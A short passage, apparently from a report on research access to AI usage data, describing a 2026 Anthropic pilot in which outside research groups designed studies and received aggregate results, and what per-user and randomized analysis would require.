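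Outside researchers have had some access to the necessary data. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results. Researchers could study a model change in the same way if Anthropic calculated how each user's behavior changed before averaging across users. For a randomized study, Anthropic would also have to assign different settings to users at random.
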